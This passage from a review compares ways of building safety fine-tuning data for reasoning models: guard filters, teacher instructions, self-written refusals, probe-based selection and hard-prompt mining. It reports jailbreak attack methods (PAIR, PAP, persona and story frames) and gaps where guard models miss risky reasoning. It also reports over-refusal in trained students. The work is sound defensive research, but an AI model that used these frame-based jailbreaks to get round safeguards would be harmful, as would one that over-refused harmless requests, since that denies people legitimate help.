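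Training on responses that resemble the student's own also seems to do little for safety. In an appendix, Jiang and colleagues replaced 20% of SafeChain's responses with safe ones from the 7B student itself. The student's safety rate on StrongREJECT was 36.4% before training, 53.4% after training on the original data, and 43.8% after training on the mixture, so the replacement erased more than half of the gain. Replacing 25% lowered the rate to 41.9%. The team describes the mixture as a cheaper way to maintain the improvement, but the original responses cost only about $200. They report no reasoning scores for the mixtures, which would have tested their view directly.

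### One guard model as filter and grader

SafeChain used Llama-Guard both to select its training data and to grade the students on StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak. A constant miss rate would not inflate the results. If Llama-Guard missed 23% of unsafe responses both before and after training, it would understate the improvement, and the 7B student's 17-point gain on StrongREJECT would really be about 23 points. But training could raise the miss rate, because any unsafe text left in the training set is text that Llama-Guard failed to recognize. A student that learned to write in that style would get a better safety score without being safer.

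Using other graders can reveal this problem. Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, tested the 7B and 8B students on four sets of harmful prompts before and after SafeChain training. They graded every response with Llama-Guard 3, Llama-Guard 4 and a search for refusal phrases. The 7B student's average gain was 21 points with Llama-Guard 3, 14 with Llama-Guard 4 and 12 with the refusal-phrase search. The corresponding gains for the 8B student were 14, 11 and 9 points.

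SafeChain training therefore makes these students safer, but the size of the gain depends on the grader. The measured gains were smaller with the newer guard, partly because it rated more of the untrained models' responses as safe. Both guards come from Meta and may make the same mistakes, while a phrase search doesn't count safe answers that aren't refusals. A human-labelled sample of the trained students' responses would settle the question, but neither team published one.

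### The missing control

The SafeChain paper, including its appendices, has no student trained on unfiltered responses or under the looser one-of-five rule. Jiang and colleagues showed that their dataset improves safety with a small loss of ability, but they did not measure what the filter contributed.

*ThinkSafe* comes closest to a test. It applied the five-of-five rule to responses that each student had written itself, without any instruction to refuse. Training Qwen3-8B on the filtered data gave no benefit, as the average of harmful responses and over-refusal was 19.6% before training and 21.3% after it. *ThinkSafe* gives the same fifth-power explanation, that the rule strongly favours prompts the model already handles safely. Its own method reached 4.5%, but it used a refusal instruction as well as a looser filter, so the gap cannot be credited to the filter alone. The rule may also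 do less harm when a separate teacher writes the responses, because they can show the student something new.

The *ThinkSafe* retests also show that guard-approved data can make a student less safe. After training on SafeChain, Qwen3-8B's rate of harmful responses to StrongREJECT rose from 4.5% to 39.0%, and the other three Qwen3 students also got worse on that benchmark. The three R1 students improved by 5 to 9 points. The Qwen3 models larger than 1.7 billion parameters already refused most of these requests, much more reliably than SafeChain's teacher did. Llama-Guard can remove the teacher's unsafe responses, but the student still learns from how the teacher reasons about harmful requests.

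A direct test of the rule would be to train identical student models on three sets drawn from the same 250,000 responses: one random response per prompt, one passing response for each prompt that has at least one, and SafeChain's selection. The public release by Jiang and colleagues contains the 40,000 selected responses and the two trained students but not the rejected responses, so running the test would require generating the responses again, at a cost of about $200.

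## The case for better teacher instructions instead of filtering

If a student model learns from how its teacher reasons, developers can try to change that reasoning instead of filtering the results. Adding an instruction to the teacher's prompt to look for risks and refuse when they are clear takes almost no effort and affects every sample, whereas a filter can only select from the samples the teacher has already written.

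Most of the evidence for this view comes from Zhang and colleagues, who also ran one of the better-controlled tests of a trace filter. They combined 200 harmful questions with 20 jailbreak templates to get 4,000 prompts, and had R1 answer them under its default prompt, which doesn't mention safety. A guard model (Llama-Guard 3 in the first version of the paper, ReasoningShield in the revised one) removed the unsafe responses, and they drew 1,000 training samples at random from the rest.

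Students trained on these default traces learned to refuse plain requests but often still answered disguised ones. The team tested four students on 50 harmful questions from AdvBench, both as written and with two attack programs. PAP rewords a question to make it more persuasive. PAIR is stronger because it uses a language model to rewrite the question repeatedly, based on the target's replies. In the first version of the paper, the average attack success rate fell from 69.0% to 4.5% on the plain questions, but only from 77.0% to 50.0% under PAIR.

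To find out why, the team read 100 unsafe responses that PAIR drew from the trained students. Most often the student was too permissive about the harm. In other cases it recognized the harm but kept reasoning until unsafe ideas appeared, or it decided to refuse but then complied. The team found similar patterns in the training samples, all of which the guard model had passed.

### Five risky patterns

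In the revised paper, a language model checks each sample against written definitions of five patterns:

- Lack of safety awareness: the trace never recognizes the request as harmful. For example, it plans a heist scene and worries only about the suspense.
- Strong vacillation: the trace recognizes the harm but hesitates over whether to supply the harmful content itself, perhaps because the user mentions a historical re-enactment.
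- Weak vacillation: the trace clearly rejects the harmful core of the request but considers going along with its harmless-looking frame, such as a persona, a story or an output format.
- Harmful additions: the trace includes information that would help someone do harm, even as a warning or as fiction.
- Reasoning-answer inconsistency: the trace decides to refuse but the answer complies, or the trace finds nothing wrong and the answer refuses without a reason.

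The invented burglar sample from the first section is a mild case of weak vacillation, because in its trace the model rules out describing any method but still offers to help with the novel. A trace in which the model plans to refuse but still plans to use the user's requested format would also count.

This pattern isn't obviously bad. Many people would want an assistant to help a novelist with a scene and leave out the dangerous part. Under the judge's instructions, the pattern counts as risky because engaging with a frame, such as a story or persona, lends it legitimacy even in a refusal. Jailbreaks such as those PAIR generates depend on frames. A student trained on these traces may learn to cooperate partly with such frames, and it may be worse than R1 at stopping before the harmful part.

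### The filter that removes weak vacillation

Guard models don't catch weak vacillation, because the text contains nothing dangerous. The share of samples with weak vacillation was 0.33 in R1's default traces and 0.66 after ReasoningShield had removed the unsafe samples. For the share to double, a sample with weak vacillation must have been about four times as likely to pass the filter as one without it. Most of the samples the guard removed therefore did not have this pattern.

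The team then removed the patterns themselves and trained students on sets of 250 samples from the same default pool. Removing the four patterns other than weak vacillation brought no gain over the guard model alone. Removing weak vacillation as well cut the attack success rate from 45.0% to 21.0%. This was surprising because a lack of safety awareness had seemed to be the main problem in the reading of 100 responses. A habit that is common in a student's failures need not come from training samples that show the same habit.

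Although the sets share a teacher, an instruction and a size, differences in their prompts could still affect the results. The traces that survive the strictest filter probably come mostly from prompts without an elaborate persona or format to make R1 hesitate, so the student may have benefited from a different mix of prompts as well as from cleaner traces. The test sets are also small.

Removing all five patterns would leave only 6.6% of the data, or about 264 samples from 4,000 prompts, which probably explains why the sets held 250. A similar share, 5.8%, earned full marks from STAR-1's judge. Zhang and colleagues see the low yield as a reason to change the teacher's instruction instead of filtering.

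The low yield is a weaker objection than it seems. A builder who wants 1,000 clean samples would need about 15,000 responses, far fewer than the 250,000 that cost the SafeChain team about $200. R1 is a more expensive teacher, and a language model would also have to judge every sample, but a research group could afford both. Finding enough varied prompts would be harder. If the 6.6% of responses that pass come mainly from simple prompts, generating more would add many refusals of simple requests but few examples of how to handle a cleverly disguised one.

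This is still the clearest evidence that filtering traces can make a difference beyond what a guard model does. None of the filters used for the three datasets in the first section checks directly for weak vacillation. RealSafe-R1's refusal check, for example, would keep a trace that hesitates over the frame before explicitly refusing.

### Three instructions for the same teacher

The main experiment compares three ways of prompting R1. The default adds no safety instruction. The second is RealSafe-R1's, which asks R1 to refuse when it sees a clear risk. The third, which the team calls improved, adds rules against the failures they had found:

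1. R1 must assess the risks first and put no harmful information anywhere in the trace or the answer.
2. If the request breaks a rule, R1 must refuse at once, "without considering any alternative ways to fulfill the request", even for fiction.
3. If the trace calls for a refusal, the answer must begin with "Sorry".
4. If there is no clear risk, R1 should answer as usual.

The second rule forbids weak vacillation almost by definition, and the third targets inconsistency between the trace and the answer.

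The table gives averages over the four students, which were the R1 distillations with 7 and 32 billion parameters and two models from the s1 project with 3 and 14 billion. The figures come from the first version of the paper. The first three columns of figures are attack success rates, and the last is average accuracy on MATH-500, AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench, all in percent. The last three rows are variants with short traces, traces that follow a template, and no traces.

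| Training traces | Plain questions | PAP | PAIR | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before safety training) | 69.0 | 66.0 | 77.0 | 51.8 |
| Default | 4.5 | 38.0 | 50.0 | 50.9 |
| RealSafe instruction | 1.0 | 5.0 | 18.0 | 50.1 |
| Improved instruction | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 51.2 |
| Short | 0.5 | 4.0 | 12.0 | 48.5 |
| Template | 1.5 | 2.0 | 7.5 | 48.6 |
| No trace | 8.5 | 18.5 | 25.5 | 51.0 |

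The teacher instruction made almost no difference on plain questions, where even default traces worked well. But the RealSafe instruction eliminated most of the PAIR attack's success, and the improved instruction reduced it further for every student. Reasoning scores barely changed, though over-refusal rose.

The revised paper reports the same pattern with higher attack success rates. Under PAIR, attack success averages 63.0% with default traces and 13.0% with the improved instruction. The gap is 50 points, compared with 43 in the earlier version, but the rates themselves aren't comparable because the two versions also mixed in different harmless data. Replacing Llama-Guard 3 with a guard built for reasoning traces did not solve the problem with the default traces.

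This is a fairly clean test of the instruction because the teacher, the starting prompts, the guard and the number of samples stayed the same, but the filtered sets still differ in which prompts they cover. Filtering cut the average length of the default samples from 774 to 566 (probably in tokens), while the average for the improved samples rose only from 382 to 397. The guard evidently removed many long default responses, presumably ones in which R1 went along with the jailbreak. The student trained on default samples therefore never saw a refusal for some of the most effective jailbreaks. Under the improved instruction, R1 refused many of them, which supplied good samples that filtering alone could not.

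Zhang and colleagues also tested the released STAR-1 and RealSafe-R1 models. PAIR succeeded against the 7- and 32-billion-parameter students 42% and 46% of the time with STAR-1, 8% and 12% with RealSafe-R1, and 12% and 8% with the improved traces. STAR-1 had the strictest filter of the three and the weakest resistance to PAIR. RealSafe-R1 used 15 times as many samples as the improved set and did no better overall, which fits the earlier evidence that quantity matters little.

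This doesn't count against STAR-1's filter itself, because the finished models differ in too many ways. The improved students had trained on jailbreak templates, and that practice with disguised requests may explain much of their advantage.

### Shorter traces and no traces

If hesitation is the problem, shorter traces might leave less room for it. The team made short traces by asking GPT-4o to think briefly about the harm before refusing, and template traces by having it check each request against eight fixed categories of harm. The short traces had an average length of 155 and the template traces 176, both less than half the average for the improved traces. Both kept PAIR's success rate low, at 12.0% for the short traces and 7.5% for the template traces.

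These two sets change the teacher as well as the length, so we can't tell whether brevity was the cause. But they show that a student can become robust without R1's style of reasoning, which is consistent with the success of In and colleagues' fixed three-part traces.

Short and template traces affected some students' reasoning scores more than others. The two R1 distillations kept their scores to within two points, while the 14-billion-parameter s1 model lost 6.4 and 7.8 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the R1 distillations hold up better because they had trained on 800,000 reasoning samples and the s1 models on only 1,000.

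Training settings also matter. The team tried three learning rates with one, three and five passes over the data. Students learned short and template traces with a low learning rate and few passes, but needed more training to learn the improved traces. Simple traces also caused more over-refusal when the settings were poor. Comparing two datasets at a single setting, as most published filter comparisons do, can therefore favour whichever one students learn faster.

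Training on samples with an empty trace and the same one-line refusal gave mixed results. The attack success rate under PAIR was 10% to 14% for three of the students, but 68% for the 7-billion-parameter R1 distillation, up from 66% before training. These students tend to leave the trace empty if they recognize harm at once, and otherwise reason at length and may comply. Their training samples don't show how to change course partway through a trace.

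*ThinkSafe* found the same weakness in the same model. Training on its refusals without the traces left the average of the harmful-response and over-refusal rates at 44.4%, compared with 29.5% with traces and 43.7% before any training. Removing the traces also cut Qwen3-4B's average reasoning accuracy from 77.2% to 57.8%. Zhang and colleagues found that training without traces did little harm to reasoning, possibly because they used far fewer samples.

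### When the student writes its own refusals

*ThinkSafe* uses a frozen copy of the student, rather than a separate teacher, to write the samples. It puts the instruction "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt." before each harmful prompt and adds no instruction to benign ones. Llama-Guard 3 then removes unsafe responses, and the student trains on the rest. The training samples leave out the instruction, so the student has to learn to refuse without being told that a prompt is harmful.

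The method assumes that a model can often recognize harm, but that its habit of following instructions overrides this recognition. If so, a short instruction can elicit a refusal, and training makes refusing the default. The table gives, in percent, the share of responses to harmful prompts that the guard discarded, and the average of the harmful-response and over-refusal rates before and after training.

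| Student | Discarded by the guard | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 4.84 | 48.2 | 29.7 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 3.29 | 35.3 | 17.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.35 | 22.6 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.16 | 19.6 | 4.5 |
| R1 distillation 1.5B | 12.86 | 50.2 | 42.2 |
| R1 distillation 7B | 2.93 | 43.7 | 29.5 |
| R1 distillation 8B | 0.48 | 39.1 | 19.1 |

Within each family, the guard discarded fewer samples for larger students, yet those students had larger relative gains. It removed almost nothing for the largest ones. If the harmful prompts were the 17,888 in SafeChain, it removed about 29 samples for Qwen3-8B. Removing 29 samples is unlikely to explain the improvement from 19.6% to 4.5%, unless those few would have done great damage.

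The R1 distillations gained less than the Qwen3 students. *ThinkSafe* says both families had prior safety training and warns that the method may fail without it. But the smaller R1 distillations probably started with little safety training to bring out (see the first section). On the 8-billion-parameter R1 student, STAR-1's data did better, at 13.6% against 19.1%, but hurt reasoning more.

The wording of the instruction also matters. On Qwen3-0.6B, asking the model to evaluate the risks and give a reasoned refusal, or to examine the user's intent, led to more harmful responses than telling it to refuse. Moving the two-sentence instruction from before the prompt to after it made little difference, and reasoning scores were stable under all four versions. The improved instruction for R1 is also blunt, so the results of both studies favour telling the model to refuse over asking it to deliberate.

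The instruction also did far better than plain sampling followed by SafeChain's five-of-five rule, but the two arms used different filters. An arm that sampled without the instruction and kept every passing response would have separated the instruction's effect from the filter's. Its outcome is hard to guess, and it would have had few passing responses to keep for prompts the student often fails.

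The theory in *ThinkSafe* treats the instruction as having a cost. It makes some of the student's own passing responses much more likely than others, which adds to the distance between the training text and the student. Suppose that a student, left alone, gives two kinds of safe response to a certain jailbreak. In 80% of them it plays along with the frame harmlessly, and in 20% it refuses flatly. Under the instruction the shares become 5% and 95%. The added distance is:

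0.05 × ln(0.05 / 0.80) + 0.95 × ln(0.95 / 0.20) ≈ 1.34

This is more than twice the 0.51 shift caused by removing the unsafe responses from a prompt the student handles safely 60% of the time. The proof shows that self-written data can still be closer to the student than a separate teacher's data, as long as the teacher's combined mismatch on harmful and benign prompts is larger than this shift. But the definition of weak vacillation covers harmless playing along. If the 250-sample ablation is right, much of the safety gain may come from shifting the data towards flat refusals, so that shift is not only a drawback to minimise.

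### Whose instructed text to use

A developer could give the same refusal instruction to a stronger model and train the student on its responses. *ThinkSafe* tried this within each model family, with teachers of up to 8 billion parameters for the two smallest students. Larger teachers did not consistently improve the trade-off between safety and reasoning. For the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 student, an 8-billion-parameter teacher raised both, but training on the student's own responses gave a better ratio of reasoning gain to safety gain.

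Using a teacher from a different model family was worse for reasoning, as the exchange between two small models in the previous section showed. In a second exchange, between Qwen3-8B and the 7-billion-parameter R1 distillation, the R1 student became 25.3 points safer, but both students again got worse at reasoning. The teachers all received the same kind of instruction, so instructing the teacher doesn't remove the need to choose the right one.

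These losses look inconsistent with the results of Zhang and colleagues, whose Qwen-based models kept their reasoning scores after training on text from R1. Those models had already learned to reason by imitating R1, so its traces probably resembled their own output. They were also trained on only 1,000 safety samples.

### What the guard still adds

None of these experiments shows that a builder can drop the filter. Zhang and colleagues screened the samples from every instruction with ReasoningShield before drawing 1,000 for training, and *ThinkSafe* screened its samples too. The results show that a guard model is not enough when the teacher gets no safety instruction. Training on 1,000 unscreened samples from the improved instruction would test whether a well-instructed teacher needs a guard, and Zhang's team already had 4,000 to draw from.

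The discard rates in *ThinkSafe* are partial evidence of how much the guard mattered. Without it, the largest students would have trained on almost the same dataset. For the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 student, about one in eight responses to harmful prompts would have been unsafe, and leaving those in could plausibly matter.

The same figures limit what another ablation can show. The team replaced Llama-Guard 3 with WildGuard, another open guard model, and got nearly the same results, with Qwen3-4B reaching 4.9% instead of 5.1%. If both guards pass almost everything, the two training sets are nearly identical and the results would be similar anyway, which weakens the team's conclusion that the method is robust to the choice of guard.

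The guard may also have had few unsafe responses to remove because the prompts came from SafeChain, whose five-of-five rule favours easy prompts. An instructed model may fail more often on harder or less familiar prompts.

López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, tried such a set. They wanted Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation, such as targeted propaganda, but still answer factual questions about politics. Before this fine-tuning, the model refused only 9.5% of the harmful political prompts. They followed the ThinkSafe recipe and used WildGuard to check whether each response was a refusal. After one attempt per prompt, 8,009 of 40,293 prompts (19.9%) had no accepted refusal. In *ThinkSafe*, Llama-Guard 3 had rejected 0.16% of the same model's responses.

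A refusal check is stricter than a test for unsafe content, and the model also treated these requests as less harmful than the usual ones. Whichever difference mattered more, a single instruction followed by a filter would have silently removed a fifth of the prompts. Those may well be the hardest prompts, because the model did not refuse them even when told to.

López-Ávila and colleagues recovered most of the missing prompts by retrying them for up to four rounds with stronger instructions each time. Only 79 prompts (0.2%) were left without an accepted refusal. Training on the completed data raised refusal of harmful political prompts from 9.5% to 84.8% and cut the average unsafe-response rate on three general benchmarks from 26.3% to 0.1%. The model also began refusing most of XSTest's safe prompts.

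Here the filter worked together with the instruction by identifying which prompts needed another attempt. Used this way, a failed check requires one more generation, and the prompt stays in the dataset. Discarding those prompts would have left the student with no training on the requests where its judgement was weakest.

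## The case for choosing prompts the model gets wrong

López-Ávila and colleagues retried the prompts on which Qwen3-8B had failed instead of discarding them. Some researchers go further and train mainly on the student's failures. They reason that an example of refusing a request teaches the student little if it already refuses that request, and more if it complies. If they are right, a builder should check how the student handles each prompt before judging how well the trace is written.

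Choosing prompts the student gets wrong ties the dataset to that student. A jailbreak that works on a 1.5-billion-parameter model may be easy for a 32-billion-parameter one to resist, so the builder has to run each new student on every candidate prompt. STAR-1's judge, by contrast, gives a sample the same grade whichever model will train on it. SafeChain's five-of-five rule does the opposite of selecting failures, since it keeps mostly prompts that its teacher already handled reliably.

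### A score from the model's internal states

Cliff-as-a-Judge, a selection method from October 2025, looks for cases where the student recognizes the harm while reasoning but complies anyway. Its developers found that many reasoning models keep a strong tendency to refuse through most of the trace, then abruptly lose it in the last few tokens, a drop they call the refusal cliff.

They measure the tendency to refuse with a linear probe, a very simple classifier that works on the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that the model computes at each token. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

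probability of refusal = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state in the last layer, w and b are the weights that the probe learns, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The developers trained the probe on refusals of harmful AdvBench prompts and helpful answers to harmless chat prompts. They identified refusals by phrases such as "I'm sorry" in the first 32 tokens of the answer. For both kinds of example, they took the hidden state at the end of the trace, just before the answer. The probe classified more than 95% of held-out examples correctly.

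Selection then takes five steps:

1. The student reasons about a prompt, and the probe assigns a refusal probability to each token of the trace.
2. The developers record the plateau, the high level that the probability reaches during the reasoning.
3. They record the level at the last step before the answer.
4. They subtract the second number from the first to get what they call the misalignment score.
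5. They rank all the examples by this score and keep as many of the highest as they want.

Three invented prompts show which kinds score highly. On the first, the student notices the harm and refuses, so the probability falls from 0.95 to 0.90 and the score is 0.05. On the second, it notices the harm but complies, so the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.15 and the score is 0.75. On the third, it never notices anything wrong, and the probability falls from 0.10 to 0.05. The score is again only 0.05, although the student failed completely.

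The method therefore selects only some of the student's failures. That may be enough if Kim et al. are right that reasoning models detect harmful prompts almost perfectly. But Zhang, Loye and colleagues found that the student's most common problem under PAIR was being too permissive about the harm, and a probe would probably show no cliff for many of those responses.

The probe may also be detecting harmful subject matter rather than refusal. All its refusal examples had harmful prompts and all its non-refusal examples had harmless ones, so it could reach 95% accuracy that way. A high plateau would then mean that the student's reasoning was about something dangerous, not that it was leading to a refusal. A harmless question that sounds alarming could also produce a cliff if the reasoning first treats it as dangerous and then correctly concludes that the student should help.

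Another probing study, *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026), raises a doubt about the cliff. It reports that a classifier can predict refusal or compliance at the beginning of the trace, and that current reasoning models make little use of the trace to deliberate about safety. If the outcome is largely settled at the start, a steady plateau followed by a late collapse should be uncommon. Both findings could hold if the two probes respond to different things. Filtering with a probe at the first token would also need much less compute, because the student wouldn't have to generate the trace.

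### Four training sets from the same 40,000 examples

The developers compared four training sets from one pool of 40,000 WildJailbreak examples: the whole pool, 21,566 examples selected by a keyword rule, 5,616 selected by Llama-Guard, and 700 selected by the probe. They trained the 8- and 7-billion-parameter R1 distillations on each set. The table gives the results in percent. The first two columns of results are attack success rates, where lower is better, and the last two are accuracy on MMLU-Pro and on ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions.

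| Student | Training set | Examples | JBB-Behaviors | WildJailbreak | MMLU-Pro | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | None | 0 | 32.0 | 19.0 | 42.7 | 40.7 |
| 8B | Whole pool | 40,000 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 40.7 | 41.3 |
| 8B | Keyword rule | 21,566 | 1.0 | 5.2 | 40.8 | 40.9 |
| 8B | Llama-Guard | 5,616 | 4.0 | 6.5 | 40.8 | 40.5 |
| 8B | Probe | 700 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 41.7 | 41.4 |
| 7B | None | 0 | 31.2 | 38.0 | 45.4 | 41.8 |
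| 7B | Whole pool | 40,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 42.9 | 39.9 |
| 7B | Keyword rule | 21,566 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 43.4 | 40.8 |
| 7B | Llama-Guard | 5,616 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 43.7 | 40.4 |
| 7B | Probe | 700 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 44.7 | 41.2 |

The developers conclude that 700 well-chosen examples make a model about as safe as 40,000 do, and that their method needs far fewer examples than the other two filters.

The table doesn't make clear which examples the two rival filters kept, but both probably kept those where they flagged the student's own response as unsafe. The developers write that the keyword rule identifies unsafe cases, and for the other filter they name only Llama-Guard. If Llama-Guard had instead checked the dataset's own responses and removed the unsafe ones, it would have rejected 86% of a dataset made for safety training, which is hard to believe. The numbers roughly fit the first explanation. The untrained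 students complied with 19% and 38% of WildJailbreak's test prompts, so if half of the pool was harmful, Llama-Guard would have flagged about 10% to 19% of it, and it kept 5,616 examples, or 14%. However, the developers give a single count for both students, whose failures would differ.

On this reading, all three filters select the student's failures. The comparison would not test whether selecting failures works better than selecting well-written traces, because none of its arms selects for good writing.

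The training responses almost certainly contain no reasoning traces. WildJailbreak dates from 2024, before R1, and Jiang and colleagues built SafeChain because existing safety datasets had only ordinary chat answers. The Cliff-as-a-Judge paper does not describe writing new responses. Its results also resemble those Jiang and colleagues got by training on GPT-3.5's short answers to WildJailbreak prompts, which reduced attack success on WildJailbreak to about 3%.

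Those short answers also cut LiveCodeBench scores by more than half. The four-way comparison would not have shown such damage, because it tested ability only with multiple-choice questions. Its ARC-Challenge scores are also weak evidence of ability. The untrained students scored about 41% on grade-school questions that mostly have four options, which suggests that they could not reason properly during the test.

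### The missing set of 700 random examples

The four sets differ in size as well as in criterion, and the results follow size closely. Averaged over both students and both safety benchmarks, attack success was 1.6% with the whole pool, 2.8% with the keyword set, 3.5% with the Llama-Guard set and 5.0% with the probe's set. The average loss on MMLU-Pro shrank in the same order, from 2.3 points to 2.0, 1.8 and 0.9. The students made one pass over the data in batches of four, so they trained for 10,000 update steps on the whole pool and 175 on the probe's set. Training for fewer steps usually changes a student less, so it should keep more of its unsafe behavior and more of its abilities, whichever examples it sees.

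The table also doesn't support the claim that the other filters need 5,616 or 21,566 examples to match the probe, since those are only the numbers they happened to keep. A random 700 of Llama-Guard's 5,616 examples might have done as well as the probe's 700. Testing that would have separated the effect of the selection criterion from the effect of dataset size.

The more important omission is a comparison set of 700 random examples from the whole pool. Without it, the experiment supports the claim that a small set can be enough, as STAR-1's 1,000 samples also suggest, but it can't show that the probe chose better examples than random sampling would have. Training on the probe's selection brought attack success down to about 5%, so the probe would be unnecessary if random examples did the same and useful if they left it at 15%.

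*Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares training on random sets of 2,400 examples with training on the full datasets they came from, using two models that are not reasoning models. The table gives the average percentage of unsafe responses across six tests.

| Dataset | Full size | Llama 3.1, random 2,400 | Llama 3.1, full | Qwen3.5-9B, random 2,400 | Qwen3.5-9B, full |
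|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIDENT-Edge | 19,000 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 5.1 | 2.8 |
| TRIDENT-Core | 26,000 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| WildJailbreak | 262,000 | 17.7 | 10.8 | 10.2 | 10.1 |

On the two TRIDENT sets, a random subset came within 2.3 points of the full data. On WildJailbreak, the source of the pool in the probe experiment, the Llama student was seven points less safe with the random subset than with the full data, while the Qwen student was almost as safe. The probe's set was 3.4 points behind its own full pool, within the range random selection produced here. The models, tests and set sizes all differ, so this comparison can't settle whether the probe selects better than chance, but it makes the lack of a random control in that experiment hard to excuse. The control would have needed only 175 update steps per student, which is very little compute compared with the run on 40,000 examples.

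A good random control would also need the right mix of prompts. WildJailbreak contains both harmful and harmless prompts, and In and colleagues found that too many harmless ones can remove most of a small set's safety effect. A random 700 from a mixed pool could fail for that reason alone. Selecting with the probe would then give better results just by picking mostly harmful prompts, which a builder can do with WildJailbreak's own labels. Drawing 700 at random from only the harmful prompts would test whether selecting by the cliff works better than selecting by the label alone.

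The developers did not measure over-refusal. Their table covers two sets of harmful prompts and two ability tests, and a student model that refused every alarming question would score very well on all four. In the closest controlled experiment, over-refusal was the main drawback of selecting hard prompts.

### The hardest half against a random half

*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (Gupta, Shah and Zhang, 2026) compared fine-tuning on prompts the model gets wrong with fine-tuning on an equal number of randomly chosen prompts. The fine-tuned models were Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, chat models that already had safety training and do not write reasoning traces.

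They took 5,000 disguised harmful prompts from WildJailbreak and had the student answer each one 64 times. Three guard models judged each answer by majority vote, and a prompt's difficulty was the share of its answers judged harmful. About half of the prompts never drew a harmful answer, and a handful drew only harmful ones. The team dropped both groups, because the first gives the student nothing to correct and the second has no safe answer to train on. That left 2,388 prompts for the 8B student and 2,488 for the 3B student. For each prompt, they randomly picked one of the student's own safe answers as the training response.

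They then trained one copy of the student on the hardest half of these prompts and another on a random half. Prompts that appeared in both halves had the same response. In a second pair of runs, they alternated each harmful prompt with a harmless one that looks like a jailbreak, such as an innocent role-play request. The table shows the attack success rate on WildJailbreak and the refusal rates on three sets of harmless prompts, all in percent. Lower is better for every column.

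| Student | Training set | Attack success | Refusals, WildJailbreak lookalikes | Refusals, WildGuardMix lookalikes | Refusals, plain harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | None | 11.5 | 22.4 | 20.2 | 4.5 |
| 8B | Hardest half | 2.1 | 83.8 | 80.4 | 32.0 |
| 8B | Random half | 3.1 | 78.6 | 74.3 | 35.7 |
| 8B | Hardest half + harmless | 5.1 | 49.0 | 51.2 | 14.3 |
| 8B | Random half + harmless | 7.9 | 30.0 | 39.8 | 16.7 |
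| 3B | None | 20.1 | 14.3 | 21.8 | 5.1 |
| 3B | Hardest half | 1.1 | 90.0 | 94.1 | 55.1 |
| 3B | Random half | 0.9 | 91.4 | 92.3 | 43.5 |
| 3B | Hardest half + harmless | 3.4 | 66.2 | 72.5 | 19.0 |
| 3B | Random half + harmless | 6.8 | 52.4 | 54.5 | 13.7 |

When the students trained only on harmful prompts, both halves cut attack success to near zero and made the students refuse most harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. With harmless prompts mixed in, attack success was clearly lower with the hardest half, by 2.8 points on the 8B student and 3.4 on the 3B student. But the hardest half also raised refusals of the harmless lookalikes by 11 to 19 points.

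So part of the safety gain is greater caution, which a developer could also get from a random half by mixing in fewer harmless prompts. For the 8B student, a straight line between the two random arms gives an estimate of about 58% refusals of WildJailbreak's harmless lookalikes at an attack success rate of 5.1%. The hardest half reached that attack success rate with 49% refusals. For the 3B student, the corresponding refusal rates are about 75% and 66%. Selection by difficulty therefore looks slightly better than changing the mixture, but the advantage would shrink or disappear if the real trade-off curve sags below the straight line, as such curves often do.

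The ablation compares easier and harder prompts among those that the student sometimes fails. No arm, including the random half, trains on the prompts that never drew a harmful answer, which were about half of the original 5,000. The ablation therefore doesn't test the most basic version of the claim, that prompts the student always handles teach it nothing. The "hardest" half includes prompts that the student usually answers safely, because the cutoff was a failure rate of only 9.4% on the 8B student and 12.5% on the 3B student. At least seven in ten of the prompts below the cutoff drew a harmful answer no more than 3 times in 64. The hardest-half students also saw their prompts in order of difficulty, which could account for some of the gap.

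A comparison with *ThinkSafe* gives the view some further support. Under the five-of-five rule, Qwen3-8B trained on its own responses to prompts it already handled and became no safer. The Llama students also trained on their own responses, written without any instruction to refuse, but to prompts on which they sometimes failed. Attack success against them fell by more than two thirds, even with a random half. The models and tests differ, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that self-written responses help most on prompts where the student is inconsistent.

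It is unclear how well this would work on the R1 distillations, which fail far more often. A failure filter would discard fewer prompts, and more prompts would draw only harmful answers, leaving no safe answer to train on. The method also takes a lot of compute. The team generated 320,000 responses to 5,000 prompts and had each one judged three times, to end up with about 1,200 harmful training prompts. With a reasoning model, each response would also include a long trace.

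### Correcting the failures instead of discarding them

A student model can learn the most from prompts it always answers unsafely, but it cannot supply safe answers to them. UnsafeChain, a 2025 dataset by Tomar and colleagues, gets around this. López-Ávila and colleagues describe it as corrective training data built from hard prompts that first drew unsafe outputs. UnsafeChain includes prompts because they drew unsafe responses, which is why SafeChain would drop them.

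Comparing UnsafeChain with SafeChain or STAR-1 could not isolate the effect of choosing hard prompts, because the correction also changes the source and style of the responses. Isolating it would require a control that applies the same correction to randomly chosen prompts.

López-Ávila and colleagues ran a small test of restoring hard prompts to the training data. They discarded the prompts for which Qwen3-8B had not produced an accepted refusal in one version of the data. In another, called Graft, they kept those prompts and paired each with a generic refusal the model had written for a different prompt. When the benign training data came from SafeChain, the student refused 15.2% of XSTest's safe prompts in the first version and 25.2% with Graft. When they replaced the benign responses with ones from Qwen3-8B, the rates were 5.2% and 4.4%, respectively.

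Restoring the hard prompts therefore raised over-refusal by ten points with one kind of benign data and did not raise it with the other. The team cautions that its builds are not perfectly matched. In the Llama experiment, too, adding harmless lookalikes changed refusal rates far more than choosing the hardest half of the prompts instead of a random half. Training on failures teaches the student to refuse a certain kind of prompt, and it needs harmless examples of the same kind to learn when not to refuse.

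### Moderate difficulty in reinforcement learning

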